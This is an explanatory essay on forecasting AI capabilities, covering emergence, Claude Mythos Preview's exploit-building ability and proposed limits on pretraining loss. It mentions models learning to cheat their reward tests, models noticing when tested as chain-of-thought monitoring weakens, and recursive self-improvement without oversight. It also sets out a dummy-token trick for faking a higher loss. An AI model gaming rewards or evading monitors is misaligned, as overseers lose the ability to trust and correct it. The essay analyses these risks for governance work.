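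The report also includes a case where simple extrapolation fails. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One such task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was a good decision given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew but rose with GPT-4, whereas extending the trend from the smaller models would have predicted a further fall.

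OpenAI planned to register predictions for more abilities before future large training runs, and hoped the whole field would adopt this goal. Outsiders learned from the report that such forecasts could work, but they couldn't repeat this one, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's compute secret and its graphs showed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total. OpenAI got the main benefit, and would have had it without publishing anything.

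### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kaplan, had explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) why a good forecast of the loss might help little in predicting particular abilities. The loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. The average can fall smoothly while performance on one task changes abruptly, just as the average weather for a season is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

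Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Gopher shows a similar pattern on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. Its versions below 6 billion parameters all scored under 30 percent, while the full model scored 60 percent. In a family of Google models that write programs, doubling the size from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters raised the success rate from 6 to 13 percent, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

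These data points are sparse. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell whether the model's ability to add appeared suddenly or improved steadily over that range.

Some abilities are surprising even though they improve without a sudden jump. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. (They think nobody should use language models for this.) Accuracy rose with model size and approached that of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. A racial bias like the one in COMPAS also grew, with larger models increasingly likely to predict wrongly that Black defendants would reoffend, compared with white ones. The improvement in accuracy was gradual enough to extrapolate, but only by someone who had thought to test a language model for this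 ability, and few people would have.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues popularized the idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected many examples, from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian, where scores stayed near zero or chance and then rose steeply as models grew.

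Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model has probability p of getting each token right, independently of the others, it gets all k tokens right with probability p^k. For illustration, the table assumes that each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per token on some task.

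| Relative compute | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | All 10 tokens right | All 20 tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 71% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 18% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 92% | 42% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 65% | 42% |

The loss falls by the same proportion at every step, but the ability seems to appear suddenly on a test of 100 questions that need 20-token answers. The two smallest models would probably answer none correctly, and the three larger ones about 3, 18 and 42.

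Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on real results. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jumps largely turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing.

The addition results fit this explanation fairly well. Most sums of two three-digit numbers have four digits. If the model gets each digit right independently, overall scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to per-digit accuracies of 32, 53 and 95 percent. Under this assumption, per-digit accuracy less than doubles as the overall score rises tenfold, from 8 to 80 percent, over a 13-fold increase in model size.

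Wei and colleagues had considered all-or-nothing scoring as an explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests. A later paper led by Schaeffer, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 20 percent and a plausible wrong one 15 percent, while a larger model gives them 40 and 45 percent. The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability but gets the question wrong, while the small one gets it right. Forecasters therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the correct one.

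Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the jumps, but the safety problem remains. A break-in either succeeds or fails, so defenders care about the all-or-nothing score. The underlying smooth measure helps only if somebody chooses it in advance, tracks it across several models and knows how it translates into success. OpenAI did this for most of HumanEval, but somebody would have to do it again for each dangerous ability.

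### Forecasts from public models

Most outsiders can't afford to train a series of models just to fit scaling laws. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses about 100 models that others had released. It reduces each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few general factors. Within a family of models, these factors rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, and families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. It then fits S-shaped curves that relate the factors to performance on harder tasks. On several supposedly emergent abilities, the curves predicted the results of stronger models from those of weaker ones. Results on simple tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

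Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Safetywashing*. They calculated the weighted combination of 14 benchmark scores that best accounted for the differences between 24 base models. This capability score explained 72 percent of the variance, and its correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.96. For 22 models with chat training, it explained 71 percent.

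Among chat models, the score also had a correlation of 0.86 with results on WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. But it was almost unrelated to how well base models resisted prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Someone who knows a model's compute can therefore guess its general ability well and its hazardous knowledge fairly well. The remaining 28 percent of the variance partly reflects models that are unexpectedly strong or weak at one thing.

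This kind of forecasting depends heavily on developers publishing each model's size and token count. Ren and colleagues used these figures to calculate training compute, but Anthropic doesn't release them for Claude.

Post-training adds more variation, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates an upper boundary, roughly the level that the best models reach with a given amount of pretraining. This may be more useful to a regulator than an average, which would understate how dangerous a model could become after someone improves it.

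### How often do the trends hold?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on 46 tasks. On only 18 of them, or 39 percent, performance followed a simple line as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, jumped, moved erratically or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different collection of text, could change the pattern completely.

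Tightly controlled experiments often find much more regular trends. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) suggests this is because models with equal loss have similar abilities when the mix of training data stays the same, even if they differ in size or architecture. Each task has its own curve relating loss to ability. These curves differ widely, and some don't rise steadily. Companies rarely keep their training data fixed from one generation to the next, and changing the data produces a new set of curves, so results from earlier models may no longer apply.

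Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) think no simple family of formulas can describe all these patterns. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, they instead trained a neural network on the records of open models at different points in their training, and used it to predict how such records continue. Across 66 tasks, its average error in predicting accuracy was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for the usual S-shaped formula. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. This is the most promising of the recent results for ordinary tasks, but a method with a low average error can still miss a sudden jump in accuracy on one task. It also needs earlier measurements of the ability being predicted.

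Other research forecasts how a finished model will behave once many people use it. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one query in a million. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss this, but a billion queries from the public would produce about 1,000 cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each test query would produce the bad behavior, even when that probability was tiny. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, including forecasts of help with dangerous chemistry.

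Such a forecast can give warning before release, which is often early enough to fix the problem. It comes too late to inform a decision about training, and it covers only behaviors the tester chose to look for.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a good test of all this because it had a dangerous ability that its predecessor largely lacked. Attackers need to find flaws in software and then build exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never succeeded at building exploits on its own. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations, for defensive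 work.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public benchmark was hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits when the model came out. They later tested it on two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, including a simulated attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

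| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target, 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |
| AISI's simulated attack, complete runs | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's simulated attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

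AISI's results also support Schaeffer's argument. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the rate of complete attacks rose from zero to 30 percent, while the number of steps completed rose by about 38 percent. Opus 4.6 had already completed about half the steps, but counting only complete attacks would have shown no progress.

### How far ahead of the trend was it?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone planning by the old trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

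The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262 percent above it. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort, so more searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage in this area came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

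AISI measures a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks and at an 80 percent success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. These rates imply 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth a year, so three months of new evidence roughly doubled the forecast for a year ahead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't measure by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's six longest tasks every time. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

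Progress went in the direction both trends predicted, but faster. The trends came from repeated tests of released models and didn't use a scaling law. But they did predict a specific ability, which a forecast of the loss doesn't do.

A narrower trend was so steep that it was hard to use. Anthropic had measured the total simulated value its models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. In models before Opus 4.5, that amount doubled every 1.1 months, which would mean growth of nearly 2,000-fold a year. The doubling time then fell to 0.7 months, although Cheng and colleagues had expected the growth to level off eventually.

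### Did anyone forecast it from scale?

No one seems to have publicly forecast Mythos Preview's hacking ability from its compute or loss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model does say that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. The company describes the leap in hacking ability as something it found by testing the model.

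Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues describe the skill as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The early signs probably included an unusually low loss, which would have been a good reason to expect those improvements. Predicting the ability to build exploits would have required a separate curve for that ability, and scores on most earlier tests were too close to zero to fit one.

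They weren't always exactly zero, though. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice on Firefox. Suppose Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each made 400 attempts, and an exploit takes ten steps, each of which can fail independently. Opus 4.6 would then have gotten each step right about 59 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview about 92 percent. A team that had measured the success rate of each step in several earlier models might have seen that working exploits were not far off, but it would still have needed to know how much better the next model would be.

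Even a perfect forecast of the loss would have left a large part of that uncertain, because it would not have included whatever reinforcement learning added. Mythos Preview shows how much can change at a late stage. AISI later received a newer version, which completed the simulated corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. It also completed a second simulation, which the first version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the two versions share pretraining, a forecast from pretraining loss would have been the same for both.

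People disagree about whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks it did not, after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger, though he considers that renewed ability a break in itself. If he is right, someone who knew the model's size might have predicted its general strength. Anthropic instead attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, which a scaling law fitted to the old methods would not have predicted. Both explanations could be true, but outsiders can't check either because Anthropic kept the details of the research confidential.

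Anthropic also adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index to include hundreds of its own benchmarks and found that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the data. Anthropic calculated this after training the new model, and the estimate has wide error bars, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough for that model. Using it as a forecast would require assuming that the faster pace will continue, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether it will.

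Scaling laws therefore showed that a stronger model was coming, but not that hacking was the ability to worry about or when it would arrive. Trends in hacking test results did point to hacking, though the predicted date was off by about seven months. The clearest evidence came from testing the finished model, when over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. A developer that sees during training that a model is unusually strong has good reason to start testing it at once for every dangerous ability on its list, including those on which its last model scored almost zero.

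## OpenAI and Anthropic publish their pretraining loss

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess how well the leading companies' newest base models predicted text. (A base model has been pretrained but not yet post-trained.) On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5, and proposed that AI developers use such figures to set shared limits on their progress. On December 4 Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and his reasons for not basing a limit on loss.

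### A measure for pacing

Both posts are about pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for this in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk appeared to endorse his plan.

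Companies that want to limit how fast their models improve need a way to measure that improvement. Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests, but Mowshowitz complained that it hadn't named a specific one. Benchmarks also soon stop being useful for measuring progress, since new models often reach the top score within a year or two. Loss doesn't have this problem, because a model can always predict text a little better until it reaches the irreducible loss, the lowest loss any model could achieve.

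Pachocki had a more theoretical reason for choosing loss. He sees pretraining as training a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, by giving shorter codes to tokens it predicts with higher probability. He thinks most other AI techniques harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. If he is right, loss, which measures compression, tracks the main source of new abilities equally well whether people or AI systems did the research.

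He linked to Amodei's essay when he explained why shared safety measures justified the help that the figures would give competitors.

### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of code from its internal codebase, which lets it compare models built years apart. No model should have seen this code in training. OpenAI's staff had talked about this test before, but the company had not published the numbers. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes staff calling the codebase their best held-out text and joking that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

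The table combines the loss figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with Faisal's account of when new abilities appeared. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
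| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics begin to emerge | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% |
| Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

These losses are much lower than the 1.97 that the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts for Chinchilla, mainly because code is more repetitive than ordinary text. Nobody can therefore work out how much compute OpenAI used by putting its losses into that formula.

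Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 0.70, so a limit there would be a precaution against unknown abilities.

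### The proposal for common limits

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's post, which contains two proposals. First, developers should agree on how to evaluate models in the next window, and how to attack each other's safety arguments for them, before anyone uses such a model. Second, they should commit to a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. They would then set another limit and repeat the process.

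Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He expects this monitoring to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. A limit on loss would give researchers time to find a replacement.

The post doesn't specify a number for the first limit or who would enforce it. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, soon said the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and connected it to the September White House accord, in which the companies had agreed to develop safety standards.

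Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubted that the milestone would work. He thinks that even if resuming is safe, researchers don't know how to get strong evidence of that and are unlikely to find out soon. Developers would then stop indefinitely or, more likely, accept weak evidence. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would help, because a company waiting to resume training is a poor judge of whether it has met the milestone.

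### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

METR published its analysis two days after Pachocki's post. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 models by release date and estimated from the data where the lines met. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The lines met in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss rose about sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

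Under standard scaling laws, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. For example, if this part of the loss starts at 0.40 and shrinks by 10 percent a year, it falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third.

For the fall in loss to become seven times steeper, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least seven times as fast. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 3^7, or about 2,200, each year, which isn't believable. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 1.5^7, or about 17, which is fast but possible for a company with new chips and better methods. So the early part of the curve needs as much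 explanation as the recent part.

That early part was close to flat. METR's first line falls slightly less in over three years than the loss fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, which was 0.08. Mowshowitz points out that the main exception before 2026 was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could evidently train a better predictor in that period but mostly released models that predicted less well, so a graph of loss by release date partly reflects which models a company chose to sell.

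The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the whole pattern as OpenAI's recovery from about two years of failing to scale up pretraining. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model known internally as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then OpenAI had far more computing power than its earlier base models had used, so it could scale up several more times in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months. The writer doesn't claim to have proved this account, but considers it the leading explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

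The other main possibility is that AI has made pretraining research itself much faster. This would be more alarming because faster research could continue or speed up further, whereas a recovery ends once OpenAI has used up the delayed research and spare chips. Pachocki suggests that AI could conceivably produce a great many basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. But we can't tell from the curve which explanation is right. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI's models had stayed on one curve, extra compute would be enough to explain the faster fall. If recent models lay well below the old curve, better methods must have contributed, though we still wouldn't know whether people or AI had found them.

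How soon a limit would matter depends heavily on the explanation. The table shows how long it would take to get from a model at 0.76 to Pachocki's next window. The middle row uses the average since GPT-4, on the assumption that OpenAI reached 0.76 in autumn 2026.

| Assumed pace | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
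| Average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

The recovery explanation suggests the middle row is right, because it treats the flat years and the steep ones as parts of the same progress. I think it is the most likely explanation for most of the break, given how flat the earlier years were. But negotiators would be unwise to rely on it, since a standard that takes a year to agree on would come too late if the bottom row is right.

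### Why do capability scores show no matching break?

If the loss measures something like general intelligence, other measures of AI progress should also have sped up around February 2026. METR checked two, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index (MCI), and found no break in either around that date.

On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a short research note. Techkoll reports that they think models differ in how well they predict the next token, which the loss measures, and in how effectively they use many tokens, for example by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Tests such as those behind ECI let a model write as much as it needs, so scores depend on both skills. The balance between these skills in OpenAI's models has varied over time.

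Suppose a capability score rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, better prediction might account for 2 of those points and better use of tokens for 12. In 2026, the split might be 9 and 5. The score would rise by the same amount in both years, but the loss would fall much faster in 2026.

The explanation is plausible, but it holds only if progress in the second skill slowed just as progress in the first sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining. The timing could also be a coincidence, or the indices may be too imprecise to show a break so soon. METR presents the note as a hypothesis and says such notes get less review than its reports.

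An earlier break gives this some support. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, splits the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, although its loss was almost flat at the time. Anthropic's scores had a similar break only in late 2025. The comment suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply have been the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later, and that AI-assisted research isn't needed to explain it. OpenAI's loss then began falling faster in 2026 without a matching change in its scores, so anyone tracking only one of the two measures would have missed a major change at the company.

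### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan called Pachocki's post a valuable contribution, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and released Anthropic's curve in response. METR then updated its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the view that OpenAI was catching up. But that wouldn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster, so there may also have been a real acceleration at both companies. The companies measure loss on different text, so readers can't tell from the curves which one has the better base model.

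Kaplan's goal is to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, meaning a process in which AI systems build better AI systems and people lose control of the result. He values loss as a research tool, but as the basis for a limit he sees three drawbacks:

1. Loss misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores while hardly changing the loss.
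2. A developer could easily game it.
3. A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

The third drawback is the most serious for safety. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to earn rewards by cheating on the tests that determine them. A limit meant to give safety researchers more time could therefore lead companies to focus more on the stage of training that worries those researchers most. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a related problem from Kaplan's post, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

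Kaplan therefore wouldn't use loss alone. He argues that a complete pacing regime would need to make up for these weaknesses. Pachocki's wording also allows for "other measurements", so they disagree mostly about how central loss should be. Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, also called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on in many possible regimes.

### Can companies compare their losses?

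Davidmanheim raises the most immediate practical problem, which is that companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token then contains less information and is easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no better.

Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000 summed over all tokens. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.80. If the other's splits it into 1,600, the loss per token is 0.625. The second model would already be past Pachocki's window, although it predicts no better than the first.

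The solution is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the company, such as the number of characters. Both models then get the same score. The OpenAI employees who replied to the objection said that adjusting for the problem wasn't hard, and they seem to be right. Davidmanheim still objects that others shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

OpenAI's curve may need the same correction. Mowshowitz notes that the company switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and worries that the graph may not account for this. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it may split the same code into fewer tokens, which would raise the loss per token. Uncorrected, this would make GPT-4o look worse than it was and create part of the flat stretch. Tokenization wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer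 again.

A shared limit also requires testing every company's model on the same text. Companies won't want to share their private code, and a public sample would soon end up in training data. An outside evaluator could instead keep a secret collection of text and run each company's base model on it. This takes little computation, but the companies would have to give the evaluator access to models they normally keep private.

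### Could a company fake a high loss?

Companies want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the usual worry is that they will exaggerate how good their models are. A limit on loss reverses this incentive, because a company close to the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, and therefore assigns zero probability to any token containing one. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so the model's loss is infinite on any text with a Z in it, however capable it is otherwise.

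A company could evade a real limit with a subtler trick. It could add a meaningless token to the vocabulary and make the model always give it a probability of 10 percent. Every other token's probability would fall by a tenth, which would add −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss. The company would then report a loss of 0.785 for a model whose true loss is 0.68. When the model is put to use, the company's software could ignore the extra token and restore the original probabilities exactly, so the model would lose no capability.

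An evaluator with access to the model could catch this by removing the token and recalculating the loss. It would be harder to catch a company that left some kinds of text out of pretraining and taught them to the model later. Stein-Perlman thinks it must be easy to raise the loss while barely hurting the abilities one cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could do this on a particular dataset, but thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. Testing on many kinds of secret text would help, because a model that was unusually bad at one kind would stand out. Even so, a limit that relied on each company's own report would be weak.

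### Does a test on code give a fair picture?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, doubted OpenAI's curve because it measures prediction of code. Developers now train their models on more code because many customers want help with programming. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily becoming more intelligent in other ways. If OpenAI sharply changed the share of code in its training data in early 2026, the break in the curve could be mostly an artifact of that change.

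Ivanov's results weigh against this. He measured the losses of open models on three collections of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each containing three datasets. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of collection. Losses on individual datasets sometimes agreed less well, which is a reason not to rely on a single dataset.

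This shows that code can be a reasonable test, but not that it was one for OpenAI in 2026, because nobody outside the company knows how its training data changed. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include, and those gains would show up most strongly on a code test. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small. Mowshowitz nonetheless doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose, which wouldn't reveal how it trains them.

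### How much would a limit slow progress?

Post-training is a harder problem. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those are ECI scores, as seems likely, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the average pace since late 2024, though OpenAI released the models only 11 months apart. A limit set at GPT-4o's pretraining loss would not have prevented o3.

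Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when the loss stays fixed. He collected 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, for which both an ECI score and the base model were available. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted a linear formula:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here a is a constant, b is the change in score for each unit of loss, and c is the number of points gained per year by models with the same loss. He first adjusted the losses for differences in tokenizers. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, and he estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

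He compared this with the best open reasoning models overall, whose scores rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 percent, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. So about half the progress among these models would have happened even if their base models had never improved at predicting text. A limit on loss could then at most halve the speed of progress, so a one-year advance would take almost two years at most.

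Ivanov says that halving the speed would still be better than nothing and might be the right amount. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. A limit might slow those models less, because the companies in his sample were free to improve both pretraining and post-training, but under a limit companies would move their best researchers and most of their chips to post-training. His sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which was worth 24 points a year. Another invention like that would cancel most of a limit's effect.

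On the other hand, developers of open models can train them on the answers of stronger closed models, which raises their scores without changing the loss of their base models. Companies at the frontier have no stronger models to train on, so some of the 6.9 points may not be available to them.

If models with the same loss keep becoming more capable, the limit would have to be tightened every year to hold capability constant. Each generation of base models would then have to predict text worse than the last, and companies would have to stop improving the better base models they already had. An additional limit on the compute used for reinforcement learning, or on scores in capability tests, seems more practical.

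### Limiting compute instead

Stein-Perlman would rather not limit models by their capabilities at all. His main objection is that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force. Capabilities could then jump if the limit ended, or if another country stole the methods and ignored the limit.

The published formulas show how large the jump could be. If a limit lasts two years and algorithmic progress makes training three to six times as efficient each year, the same compute would be 9 to 36 times as effective when the limit ends. With the exponents in the corrected Chinchilla formula, that would remove between a third and almost half of the loss above the floor in a single generation.

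His preferred alternative is a compute cap, a limit on the total computing power a company can use. His second choice is deployment lags, mandatory delays before a company puts a new model to use. A compute cap would also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan gives this view some support by calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Governments can also count chips more easily than they can measure the loss of a secret model.

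A cap on individual training runs alone would be much weaker. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, favored perplexity over compute because perplexity also reflects gains from better methods.

A cap on total compute and a limit on loss could work together. The cap would slow research, and the limit would stop a company from immediately using a lucky discovery. Davidmanheim would start with something stricter, a stop to all training until the companies have agreed on rules. A cap on total compute would cost companies more than a limit on loss, because many use the same chips to serve customers. That may be one reason OpenAI proposed the limit on loss first.

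### What did outsiders and competitors learn?

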